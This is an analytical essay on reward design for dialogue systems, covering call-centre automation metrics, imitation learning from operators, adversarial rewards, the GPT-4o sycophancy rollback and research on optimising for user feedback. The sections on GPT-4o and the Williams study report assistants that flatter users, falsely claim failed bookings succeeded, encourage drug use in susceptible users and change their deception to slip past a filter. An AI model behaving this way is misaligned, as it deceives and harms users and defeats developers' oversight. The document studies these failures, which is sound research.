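Better evidence comes from SpeechCycle, a New York company whose telephone systems helped cable customers with television and internet faults. *One Year of Contender* (Suendermann and Pieraccini, 2012) describes how the company let its systems learn from live calls. Wherever designers could not decide between several prompts or troubleshooting steps, they installed all of them and had the system choose at random. A program then compared the results and sent more calls to the alternatives that were more likely to be best, while still sending a few to the others in case conditions changed.

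The company ran 233 of these experiments on 39 million calls. One, which covered 13.5 million calls, compared ways of finding out what was wrong with a caller's television. Its best alternative would have automated about 40,000 more calls a month than its worst. For the ten most effective experiments together, Suendermann and Pieraccini put the gain at about 100,000 automated calls a month. That total is closer to an upper limit than to a measured gain, because it compares the best alternative in each experiment with the worst, and designers might not have picked the worst.

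The reward was:

R = T_A · A − T

A is the automation rate, T is the average call length, and T_A is the call time the owner would accept in exchange for one more automated call. T_A depends on staff salaries and the cost of hosting and telephone lines. Suendermann and Pieraccini knew of methods for estimating how callers experience a call, but report that the clients and managers behind industrial systems often insist on measures directly tied to savings.

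Their definition of automation is stricter than containment, because a call counts only if the caller got what they rang for. Suppose T_A is 15 minutes, and calls last 5 minutes on average under policy A and 4 under policy B. Policy A then scores 15 × 0.80 − 5 = 7, and policy B scores 15 × 0.70 − 4 = 6.5. If every call kept from staff is wrongly logged as automated, B's score rises to 10.25 and it wins by a wide margin.

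The conflict would remain even if the logs were correct. If T_A falls below 10 minutes, perhaps because the company pays its staff less, B scores higher even under the strict definition, although nothing has changed for the callers. The formula also gives no credit for a successful transfer. A third policy that solved 80% of calls and let the other callers hang up would score at least as well as A, and its calls would probably be shorter.

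The strict definition is also hard to apply because some hang-ups are ambiguous, a problem El Asri and colleagues had to deal with. *A Handsome Set of Metrics to Measure Utterance Classification Performance* (Suendermann, Liscombe and colleagues, 2009) describes the same problem in commercial systems. *From research to industry*, an article from the French telephone company Orange, lists it among the obstacles to using reinforcement learning commercially.

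Even when a call reaches its proper end, the caller's problem may not be solved. *How am I Doing?* (Suendermann, Liscombe and colleagues, 2010) describes a caller who said "Cannot send e-mail". The automated troubleshooter walked him through sending a message to himself and supposedly fixed the fault. When the system asked whether he needed anything else, he said yes and described the same problem again. The system repeated the same steps, and he then asked for a person. If the log had ended after the first round, someone reading it could easily have counted the problem as solved.

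*How am I Doing?* argues against judging a telephone system by a single number, but Suendermann and Pieraccini, who co-wrote it, used one to train their own system. They did so because nobody can listen to hundreds of thousands of calls, and an algorithm that has to choose the best option needs one score to compare. A manager can look at several measures and decide that a cheaper system treats callers too badly, but a learning system can take that treatment into account only if someone has included it in the reward.

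### When a transfer helps

Callers are sometimes better off not being transferred to staff. In *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models*, Paek and Horvitz (2004) wanted to replace rules of thumb about transfers with a cost-benefit analysis. They combined a prediction of whether the call would fail with a model of the queue for a human operator.

Suppose, for illustration, that the machine has a 60% chance of solving the problem in 2 more minutes, and the queue for staff is w minutes long. A caller who stays with the machine waits 2 + 0.4w minutes on average, while one who transfers now waits w, so transferring saves the caller time if the queue is shorter than 3.3 minutes. If the owner counts each call to staff as 2 minutes in addition to the caller's waiting time, the owner prefers an immediate transfer only if the queue is shorter than 1.3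 minutes. With a queue of 2 minutes, the caller would do better to transfer, but the owner would rather the caller stay with the machine.

Horvitz and Paek (2007), in *Complementary Computing*, likewise found that the best moment to transfer a call depends on the system's competence and how busy the receptionists are. This counts against any fixed containment target. A 20% transfer rate might be sensible on a quiet morning but leave callers waiting at lunchtime. Calculating when to transfer also requires the owner to state how many minutes of a caller's time one staffed call is worth, which a containment target leaves unstated.

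### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Developers of chat assistants can also optimise the wrong thing, even though they have no staff to protect from calls. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI said the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

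OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the role of user ratings in making a model more sycophantic. The company trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believed that the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

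A small change in weighting is enough to produce this effect. For example, the main signal might give a balanced answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while 60% of users approve of the balanced answer and 90% approve of the flattering one. If the reward adds 5 points times the approval rate, the balanced answer scores higher, 11 to 10.5. If it adds 10 points times the approval rate instead, the flattering answer scores higher, 15 to 14, even though the users' opinions haven't changed.

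OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial could not have been much of a safeguard, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both the training and the trial.

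In its own early assessment, OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. It does not report retraining the model without the ratings to see how much of the sycophancy would disappear. So the ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

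### Training on nothing but approval

Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effect of user approval in isolation. (This is not the Williams of the flight-booking example.) They used simulated users because exposing real people to a model that might learn to harm them would have been costly and ethically doubtful.

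The experiment repeated a short cycle. An assistant talked with simulated users, and a second language model, which played the users, decided whether each would give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Training then made the approved answers more likely and the disapproved ones less likely, and the new version of the assistant went back to the users. The assistant started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The users brought four kinds of conversation:

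- They wanted help with a booking.
- They described a personal problem, such as a temptation to use drugs, as they might to a therapist.
- They asked whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- They asked about politics.

In the booking conversations, the assistant's booking tool always failed, and the user could not see the error. Simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant admitted the failure, and the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather, or kept asking for details as if it had not tried to book.

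In the other conversations, the assistant learned to agree with any political view, however extreme, to leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the assistant could only discover them through random variation in its own answers.

Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about a drug problem wants encouragement to use drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of users who rewarded harmful answers. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the other users came across as independent. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

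Targeting earns the most reward even when few users are susceptible, as long as the assistant can tell them apart from the others. If 98 out of 100 users approve only of sound advice and 2 approve only of harmful encouragement, an assistant that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, and one that adapts to each group gets 100. With 20 susceptible users, the totals would be 80 and 100. A smaller group therefore reduces the gain from targeting, and it may also slow down learning. The result also held when the descriptions did not say outright that a user was gullible.

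This kind of harm does not show up in averages. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A developer who looked only at overall satisfaction would see an improvement.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety training into each round, in some runs as much as 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking experiment it changed the form of the deception. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and more often steered users away from booking, which the filter was less able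 to recognise.

The main weakness of the study is that a language model generated the users' approval. The researchers concede that their simulated users are not representative, and that one of the four settings, the advice on trying something harmful, is unrealistic. They argue that the 2% result makes this less important, since only a few real people need to reward bad answers. That seems right as an argument about incentives, but it doesn't show how often the behaviour would occur in a real product, where harmful approvals would be mixed with many sensible ones and with other reward signals. The behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards.

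### Longer conversations and return visits

Some developers reward a chatbot for how much people use it instead of asking them to rate it. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) did this with Chai Research's social chatbots in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' behaviour. The chatbot then generated several possible replies, and the reward model filtered out those with low scores. In trials with groups of 10,000 new users a day, conversations became up to 70% longer on average, and the share of users who came back (retention) rose by more than 30%.

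These results are strong evidence that a company can deliberately increase engagement, but they do not establish that the users were better off. A longer conversation might mean that someone enjoyed it or that they could not stop. Suendermann and colleagues observed a similar ambiguity in telephone systems, where a call may be long because the system asks too many questions or because the caller likes using it.

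Longer sessions can also go with fewer return visits. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that, among users of Zo, an earlier social chatbot, the 10% with the longest sessions came back less often than average, and the 10% who came back most often had shorter sessions. This is consistent with the Chai results, since a better chatbot may make everyone talk longer and return more, even if the people who talk longest differ from those who return often. But a developer who rewards the number of turns, as Microsoft did with XiaoIce, cannot assume that more turns will bring more visits. The Zo data are correlational, so they don't show what would happen if a designer made sessions shorter.

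Another approach combines approval with engagement. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users would give an answer a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, the predicted and actual rates of these reactions had a correlation of 0.95. The reactions also correlated with long-term retention, which the paper cites as a reason to use them as a measure of satisfaction.

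The first finding means that the developer can forecast how many hearts an update will get, but not whether hearts are worth having. Retention is evidence that they are only if people return because the assistant helps them. The paper warns that the reward model would overweight positive tone if developers used it alone, and recommends combining it with checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. OpenAI also combined several signals, so a developer who follows this advice still has to weight them correctly.

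### Three different failures

A false booking, a flattering answer and a caller who gives up can all raise a reward, but they need different remedies.

The user with the false booking is misinformed. They want a real booking and would withdraw the thumbs-up if they saw the error message. The developer can fix this by checking the booking database instead of asking the user, by showing the user the confirmation from the airline, or by asking for a rating after the trip.

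A user who enjoys flattery or encouragement may already have all the facts. Someone who wants to hear that leaving a job in anger is brave will probably approve of an answer that agrees, and no information in a database would change their mind. What the user likes at first then conflicts with their interests. A later rating can help if they come to regret the decision, which is why OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is appealing. A later rating helps less if the assistant has changed what the person believes or wants, because they may then keep approving of bad advice for years.

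It is also harder to say who should judge what is good for a user. Overruling a user's rating requires such a judgment, and in practice the company that owns the assistant makes it. OpenAI has a document for this purpose, the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. Few people would object when the subject is drug use or violence, but on a career decision or a religious question, a company that corrects users' preferences for their own good could be imposing its own preferences.

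The callers who give up under policy B understand their interests and know that nobody solved their problem. They would say so if asked. But the owner measures the containment rate, which does not include ratings, so better ratings would not help these callers. Only the owner can change the measure, and it has little financial reason to if losing a caller costs the company less than transferring one.

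Real cases can combine these failures. The GPT-4o update gave users answers they liked at the time, but OpenAI also looked at usage patterns in its trial, and these matter to the company whether or not the use benefits people.

### Why developers still need users' feedback

Paid outsiders usually do not know what the user wanted, so leaving the judging to them may not be safer. A paid judge who read the records of the appointment system discussed earlier would have missed the wrong bookings, just as the machine did.

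Experts who listen to whole calls do not reliably agree either. Suendermann and colleagues had specialists in telephone systems rate 446 calls from 1 to 5 for how well the system treated the caller. In a test of consistency, one specialist gave a call a 1 and another gave the same call a 5. Averages over many calls were much steadier, so such ratings can still be useful for comparing systems, but they are a weak basis for deciding whether a particular caller got what they needed.

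Paid judges can also be fooled. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which training on human judgements led language models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions. But they see one advantage in using paid judges, because the model normally has no information about the judge who will score its answer. It can therefore learn tricks that work on judges in general, but not single out a gullible one. Gullible users are easier to target, because a conversation that reveals a user's needs also reveals their weaknesses.

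Users' feedback is free, plentiful and close to the goal that matters, so it is worth using. But most of the evidence is against making it the whole reward, especially when the assistant can adapt to each user. Complaints seem safer to rely on than praise. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a developer can have someone read that conversation to find out what. When a user gives a thumbs-up for a booking that was never made, nobody has a reason to check the conversation.

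## What does a system learn by imitating an operator in a different position?

A developer can train the machine to copy what operators did in recorded calls, without inferring a reward from those calls. This avoids inferring a wrong reward, such as one that treats a manager's call-length target as something callers want. But the operators heard the callers, while the machine has only the speech recogniser's text.

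### The average operator

Direct imitation treats the recordings as a list of examples. Each one pairs o, the information the machine would have received, with a, the action the operator took. Training adjusts the policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

maximise over π: Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

If operators booked Austin in 70% of the recorded calls where the recogniser's text contains "Austin", and Boston in the other 30%, a policy that books Austin with probability 70% scores −0.61 per call on this objective. A policy that books Austin with probability 90% scores −0.76, because the logarithm heavily penalises giving a low probability to something the operators did fairly often. The best score always comes from matching the operators' frequencies.

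The operators based their choices on the full situation s, which includes what they heard. With enough recordings, the imitator therefore learns this policy:

π(a | o) = Σₛ P(s | o) · π_operator(a | s)

A system that imitates the operator learns an average of what the operator would do in each situation that could have produced the text, weighted by the probability of that situation. A belief state uses the same weights to average rewards, so the machine can calculate that a question would be worth asking. The imitating system learns only actions that the operators took, so it won't learn to ask a question if they never asked one.

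In the earlier call about Austin and Boston, a right booking earns 20 points, a wrong one loses 20, asking a question loses 1, and the recogniser gets the city right 70% of the time. Suppose for simplicity that the operator hears every city correctly. The imitator then books the city in the text 70% of the time and the other city 30% of the time, as the operator did, but it cannot tell which calls the recogniser got wrong. It is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of calls and earns 3.2 points on average. An imitator that always takes the most likely action books the city in the text every time and earns 8 on average. Confirming first would earn 19, but neither imitator ever confirms, because the operator never did.

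| Recogniser gets the city right | Imitator that samples | Imitator that takes the likeliest action | Confirming first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| 70% | 3.2 | 8 | 19 |
| 90% | 12.8 | 16 | 19 |
| 99% | 19.2 | 19.6 | 19 |

Imitation works well when the system recognizes speech as accurately as the operator does. When it doesn't, more recordings only bring the policy closer to the operators' average behavior. Including a few calls in which operators asked clarifying questions doesn't help much either. If operators had to ask in 5% of calls because of a bad line, and the transcripts don't show which lines were bad, the system learns to ask in a random 5% of all calls. Low confidence scores from the speech recognizer might identify some of the bad lines, but the system would still ask only as often as operators who could hear the caller better than it can.

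In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that learns how to pick fruit by imitating people. The people squeeze a fruit to check whether it is ripe, but the robot can only look. When it is unsure, the robot should turn the fruit around and look at the other side, but the people never demonstrate this because they can tell by squeezing.

They also adapt a classic puzzle with two doors. One hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other a tiger, with a penalty of 100. Listening at the doors has a penalty of 1. The expert knows where the tiger is and goes straight to the gold. To an imitator without that knowledge, the expert seems to choose doors at random, and copying this earns −45 on average without discounting. Listening first earns 9 if it always reveals the tiger. Taking the most likely action doesn't help, because the expert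 seems equally likely to choose either door.

The loss can grow when a task takes many steps. In an example from *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), a teacher knows which end of a line holds the goal, but the learner can see only a short distance. Imitation makes the learner go left or right with equal probability at every step until it can see whether the goal is at one of the ends. Suppose both ends are ten steps away and the learner recognises the goal only on reaching it. Picking a direction and turning back if it is wrong takes 20 steps on average, while choosing at random at every step takes about 110. The paper's algorithm also uses rewards from the environment, which a company with only recorded calls lacks.

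### Six wizards and a music player

*Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications* (Rieser and Lemon, 2011) compares a policy learned by imitation with one trained on a reward, and tests both with real users. The system is a music player for cars. After a driver asks for music, it searches a database, then decides when to stop asking questions and present the results, and whether to read them aloud or list them on a screen.

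Six wizards and 21 users took part in the first experiment, which was in German. The users operated a driving simulator while they talked. The wizards worked from transcripts that a program had damaged, so they were closer to the machine's position than ordinary operators are. The program left 60% of the utterances intact, deleted a fifth of the words from another 20%, and deleted half the words from the rest. The wizards could say whatever they liked, and a speech synthesiser read their words to the users, who all believed they were talking to a machine.

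The wizards were not very good at this job. One answered a request for "Layla" by displaying 142 versions, and others asked too many questions before showing anything. Users' average ratings of how each wizard combined speech and screen ranged from 1.67 to 3.5 out of 5. The wizards' satisfaction scores fell slightly as they handled more sessions.

Rieser and Lemon then built a policy to imitate the average wizard. The learning programs found a simple rule for choosing between speech and screen: read out up to three results, and show four or more on the screen. This rule predicted the wizards' choices about 94% of the time, though no wizard followed it strictly.

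The researchers found no pattern linking when the wizards presented results to the 16 features recorded for each situation, such as the number of results, the questions asked so far and the number of deleted words. The best program predicted the wizards' choice correctly 53.5% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common choice. The imitator therefore presented results at a fixed rate of 48% and followed hand-written rules the rest of the time.

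The averaging formula gives a fixed rate when the learner's information is unrelated to the operator's choice. The wizards may have had good reasons that the 16 features left out, such as how a user phrased a request, or they may have followed no consistent rule. The recordings do not show which explanation is correct, and the imitator would behave the same way under both.

For the second policy, the researchers fitted a reward to the users' questionnaires, much as Walker had done with ELVIS:

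task ease = −20.2 · turns + 11.8 · task completion + 8.7 · presentation score

The presentation score depended on how many results the system gave. For results shown on screen, it peaked at about 15 items. For speech, it fell with every extra item and became negative at four. The formula explained only about 12% of the variation in the ratings. The policy was trained on roughly 20,000 simulated conversations, with simulated users based on the users in the recordings.

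| | Imitated policy, simulation | Reward-trained policy, simulation | Imitated policy, real users | Reward-trained policy, real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −1,741.3 | 44.1 | −628.2 | 37.6 |
| Average turns | 8.4 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Average items shown on screen | 61.4 | 11.2 | 52.2 | 8.7 |

Rieser and Lemon report that the second policy gained 50 times more reward in simulation and almost 18 times more with real users. These ratios mean little, because the imitated policy's rewards are negative and the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 2,000 points to every conversation would reduce the ratios to about 8 and 1.5 without changing which policy is better. The figure of 18 seems to come from dividing the difference between the two policies' rewards by the second policy's reward. The same calculation gives about 40 for the simulation, not 50.

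The large negative rewards come mostly from long lists. In one simulated conversation, the imitated policy displayed well over a hundred songs and scored −18,701. The seven turns account for only −141 of that. Users probably did dislike these lists, but the penalty is so large because the curve falls more and more steeply as a list gets longer, even though no user could give a rating below 1.

The ratings from the second experiment are better evidence. Seventeen people used both systems, for a total of 204 conversations, while counting objects in a driving simulation. On a scale up to 7, they rated the reward-trained policy higher than the imitated one for ease (5.51 versus 4.78), timing (5.36 versus 4.42) and willingness to use the system in future (4.68 versus 3.86). All three differences were statistically significant. The paper's conclusion gives the increase in task ease as 49%, but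 these averages differ by 15%. People did not do significantly better at the counting task with either system.

The reward-trained policy was better mainly because it showed shorter lists and presented them at better moments. The users' ratings contained information about both, while the wizards' behaviour mostly reflected their bad habits. But the comparison put imitation at a disadvantage, because Rieser and Lemon copied the average of six wizards, including the weak ones, and had to leave the timing to chance. Following Passonneau and colleagues' advice to learn from the best wizard might have produced a stronger imitation policy. The highest-rated wizards in the music study also varied their behaviour most from session to session, so a single rule about the number of results would have described them poorly.

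The second experiment also used typed input, so the system received exactly what users wrote. The study therefore shows what happens when a system copies an operator's mediocre choices, but it doesn't measure how much worse a system does when it hears users less accurately than the operator.

### Rewarding a machine for passing as human

Another way to imitate people is to reward the machine when its replies look human. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017) does this with a classifier, a program that estimates the probability that a person wrote a reply. The machine receives this probability as its reward. The classifier keeps training on human replies and the machine's latest replies, so the machine has to keep improving to earn the same reward. The method needs recorded human conversations but no ratings.

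This training is unstable. Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2018) warn in *Dialogue Generation* that the system can end up giving the same ungrammatical answer to everything. They added a bonus for variety and used conversations from film scripts to train a reward model that scores every word.

Liu and Lane (2018), in *Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, applied the idea to restaurant search. Their classifier took the whole conversation as input, including the user's dialogue acts, a summary of the database results and the system's actions. The system first learned by direct imitation, then practised with a simulated user. After 6,000 simulated conversations, its success rate was 7.4% higher than that of the policy trained only by imitation, compared with a 4.2% improvement from a hand-designed reward.

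However, the classifier had learned from more than human examples. Before the practice began, Liu and Lane trained it on 500 successful conversations and 500 random ones. The successful ones included conversations between their own system and the simulator, which they could label only by knowing what the simulated user wanted. The classifier was no use as a reward when trained with 100 labelled successes, and it brought no real improvement with 250. So the gain came partly from information about success, which recordings of operators do not always include.

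Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019), in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, replaced the verdict on the whole conversation with a reward for each turn:

r(s, a) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

The function f serves as the classifier. Training raises its value for actions in human conversations and lowers it for the machine's own actions. The second term gives a bonus for actions the policy rarely takes, which keeps it from settling on a single way to behave. The researchers used MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,483 conversations between people about hotels, restaurants, trains and similar topics. They tested the policies on two simulated users, one that followed hand-written rules and one that was a neural network.

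| Reward | Success with the rule-based user | Success with the neural user |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set, for success and few turns | 59.1% | 18.3% |
| Liu and Lane's method | 61.2% | 16.4% |
| Guided dialogue policy learning | 86.5% | 19.7% |

The learned reward beat the hand-set one by 27 percentage points with the rule-based user, even though the hand-set reward used the simulated user's actual goal. When the researchers added up the learned rewards and gave the total at the end, success fell to 76.4%, so giving them turn by turn helped. Paid judges who read pairs of these conversations also tended to prefer the new method. But the method's lead almost disappeared with the neural user. Takanobu and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's often unreasonable replies, which made it hard for any policy to learn.

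People completed only 75% of the tasks in the original recordings, but this doesn't show that the machine was better than a human operator. Takanobu and colleagues note that the people playing the users may have forgotten to ask for everything on their list. The simulated users also exchanged dialogue acts with the system directly, so there were no recognition errors.

Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues (2023), in *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?*, asked what the comparison with the machine's own behaviour adds. Without it, f gives a high reward to nearly everything that people did in the recordings, so the machine can keep collecting that reward by repeating itself. In one example, the system asks "Would you like to try abc restaurant?" and the user asks for details, over and over. The comparison discourages such loops because the machine repeats itself more often than people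 do.

Shimoyama and colleagues removed the comparison and gave a large penalty for taking the same action twice in the same state. For other actions, the reward depended on how typical they were of the human recordings. They report that this worked as well as the original method. If so, much of the benefit of the comparison came from preventing repetition, and a designer could get that benefit by adding one rule. On a noisy line, though, the rule could wrongly penalise the system for asking the caller a second time to repeat, because the state may not change if the recogniser fails twice in a row.

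None of these experiments tests what happens when the operator hears better, but the answer is fairly clear from the mathematics. According to Shimoyama and colleagues' analysis, the ideal f gives an unlimited negative reward to anything the machine does more often than the people in the recordings. In real training the penalty is far smaller, but it works in the same direction. In the two-city call, the machine needs to confirm every time and the operator never does, so a confirming question makes the machine easy to recognise.

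The result depends on what the classifier receives. If it receives only the recogniser's text and the action, it cannot distinguish the sampling imitator's calls from the operator's, because both book the city in the text 70% of the time. Further training against the classifier therefore cannot improve the imitator, and its score stays at 3.2.

If the classifier is also told whether the booking was right, every example from the operator is an immediate, correct booking. The machine can match this 70% of the time by booking the city in the text and 30% of the time by booking the other one, so it learns to book the city in the text. This raises its earnings to 8. But a call with a confirming question still differs from all of the operator's calls, even if it ends in a correct booking. Asking would score best only if the classifier judged the outcome alone, and a developer who can check outcomes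 could use them as the reward without a classifier.

Liu and Lane recognised a version of this problem. As their system improved, some of its conversations were as good as the original examples but looked different, so the classifier was likely to give them low rewards. They therefore let users occasionally report that a conversation had gone well, and added those conversations to the classifier's positive examples. In simulation, the system's success rate improved when it received such feedback 10% or 20% of the time. This could train a classifier to accept confirming questions, provided the system asks some before low rewards train it not to.

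### Correcting the machine turn by turn

Imitation has another weakness, even when the machine and the operator have the same information. Good operators seldom get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it. If a machine makes a mistake in 5% of turns and never recovers, only 60% of ten-turn calls go entirely right.

Liu, Tür and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback*, therefore had their system make its own mistakes and learn from corrections. It booked cinema tickets and kept a record of what it thought the user wanted, such as the film, the date and the number of tickets. Training had three stages:

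1. The system learned from recorded conversations by direct imitation.
2. It held new conversations. After each turn, an expert user corrected any errors in its record of the user's goal. The researchers added these conversations to the training data and trained the system again.
3. It held more conversations and received 15 points for each success and −1 for each turn.

The second stage teaches the system about situations that its own behaviour leads to. The researchers wanted to keep this stage short because it takes a lot of work: somebody has to check every turn, whereas the third stage needs only one verdict per conversation.

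After the first stage, the system recorded the whole goal correctly 84.6% of the time in conversations like those in its training data. This fell to 50.5% when it interacted with a user who phrased things in new ways. After 500 corrected conversations, accuracy rose to 67.5%. Paid judges read 100 conversations from each version and rated every system turn from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.99 after the first stage, 4.38 after 1,000 corrected conversations and 4.60 after the final stage.

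A simulator played the user throughout the training, so we cannot tell from these numbers whether real customers would put up with correcting a machine at every turn. The judges' scores are a useful check, but the judges read transcripts of simulated conversations and were not trying to buy tickets themselves.

When a machine mishears users, it matters that the expert corrects the record of the user's goal and not the system's action. Suppose the transcript reads "Austin", but in 30% of such calls the expert, who knows what the caller wants, enters "Boston" as the goal. The machine learns to give Austin a probability of 70%, which is the correct probability given the transcript. Averaging over what the machine cannot hear causes errors only when the machine averages actions.

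The third stage can then teach the machine how to act on that belief. Under Liu and colleagues' reward, booking at once in the two-city call would earn 0.7 × 15 − 1 = 9.5 on average, and asking first would earn 15 − 2 = 13. The machine can therefore learn to ask first, although no one has shown it a confirming question.

If the expert corrected the actions instead, knowing that the caller wants Boston, they would replace "book Austin" with "book Boston". The machine would again be copying a choice that it lacks the information to make. The learner on the line has the same problem, because it still cannot see the goal when the teacher tells it which way to go. An expert who corrects actions should therefore see only what the machine sees. A sensible correction would then be to ask the caller which city they want.

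### Is it safer to copy people?

An advantage of training a machine by imitation is that it has no score to exploit. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, an assistant rewarded for users' approval learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through. Direct imitation would not push a machine to invent that trick. If honest operators in the recordings admitted to failed bookings, and the machine can see the error message, it will learn to admit to them too. A company can also review its recordings beforehand to get an idea of what the machine will do.

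This protection is weaker when the machine has less information than the operator. An operator who heard the caller can safely book Boston without checking. If the machine does the same, it can send three callers in ten to the wrong city. Someone reviewing a list of its actions would see only things that people had also done.

One possible response is to make operators read the recogniser's text, which gives them a reason to confirm the city. The machine can copy that, so imitation keeps most of its advantages. But the company cannot use its existing recordings and has to collect new ones, with staff who find the work unfamiliar. The wizard experiments also showed that people can get more out of bad text than a program can, so this change narrows the gap between operator and machine but may not close it.

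Another response is to use imitation only as a starting point. Liu and Lane, Takanobu and colleagues, Shimoyama and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all began with imitation and then trained on some kind of reward. Imitation helps because a system that begins with a reasonable policy succeeds often enough to learn from its successes. When Liu and colleagues trained the ticket system on rewards alone, its success rate was still very low after 10,000 simulated conversations.

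The second stage gives up some of the safety of pure imitation, because the system again has a score that it may learn to exploit. The developer has to decide which risk is greater. Pure imitation seems reasonable when the input is clear and the operators are honest and competent. If the system often mishears, though, imitation guarantees a known kind of failure, and I expect most developers would prefer a carefully checked reward.

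### Answers the model could not have known

The same problem can arise in language models even when no speech is involved. A chat assistant learns to imitate answers from people who may have known or looked up information that the model lacks.

Suppose someone asks when a little-known novelist was born, and the writer looks up the year and gives it. The model has learned only enough to narrow the date to ten equally likely years. As in the two-city call, under the averaging formula the model will name one of them in the writer's confident style, and it will be wrong nine times out of ten. It won't learn to say "I don't know", because the writer did know.

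The error can also spread through the rest of the answer. The writers nearly always state the right year, so they can safely build on it. A model that imitates them will build on its own guess in the same way, and may use it to calculate how old the novelist was when the first book appeared.

The remedies resemble those for telephone systems. Writers can put themselves in the model's position by answering "I don't know" to questions it cannot answer, although somebody must first find out which questions those are. The developer can also let the model look things up, much as a telephone system can ask a confirming question.

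Training on a reward can help too, but only if the reward makes a wrong answer worse than no answer. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one lose k points, and "I don't know" earn nothing. A model that is right with probability p should then guess only if:

p > k / (1 + k)

If k is 1, the system should guess when it is more than 50% sure, and if k is 3, when it is more than 75% sure. If k is zero, it should always guess, even with a 10% chance of being right. A developer who counts only right answers therefore rewards the same guessing that the system learned by imitation. Judges who cannot check the facts may also reward it, since a confident wrong year can look better to them than admitting ignorance.

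The training objectives favour guessing, but we can't infer from this how often a particular assistant guesses. A model may also repeat false statements from its training text, and its developer may have penalised wrong answers heavily enough to stop it from guessing. To measure the effect of imitation, a researcher could train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with the writers' full answers and the other with those answers replaced by "I don't know" wherever the model lacked the knowledge. The researcher could then compare how often each copy invents an answer to new questions.

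## Can a system work out both what the operator perceived and what the operator wanted?

An operator's choice depends on what they heard and what they wanted, and a recording usually shows neither. In the two-city call, booking at once makes sense if c, the penalty for asking a question, is at least 40(1 − p), where p is the chance that the operator hears the city correctly. An operator who never asks may therefore hear very well or strongly dislike asking questions. So far the analyst has known or assumed p and solved for c. In practice the analyst knows neither, and can't determine both from one fact about the operator's behaviour.

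Take again the operator who books at once in 62% of calls and asks in the rest, and suppose that they are noisily rational with α at 0.85. Every row of this table predicts that 62% exactly:

| Operator hears the city correctly | Penalty for a question | What a machine that hears 70% should do |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | ask |
| 95% | 2.6 | ask |
| 85% | 6.6 | ask |
| 70% | 12.6 | book at once |

The machine should ask whenever the penalty is below 12, which in this table means whenever the operator hears more than 71.5% of cities correctly. The analyst therefore needs to know only that the operator hears slightly better than the machine here, not the exact value of p. But this result depends on α. An operator with α at 0.04, whose choices respond only weakly to the rewards, would also book at once in 62% of calls if they heard 99% of cities correctly and a question carried a penalty of 13.15.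 That penalty is above 12, so a machine with it should book at once.

### Behaviour fits any reward

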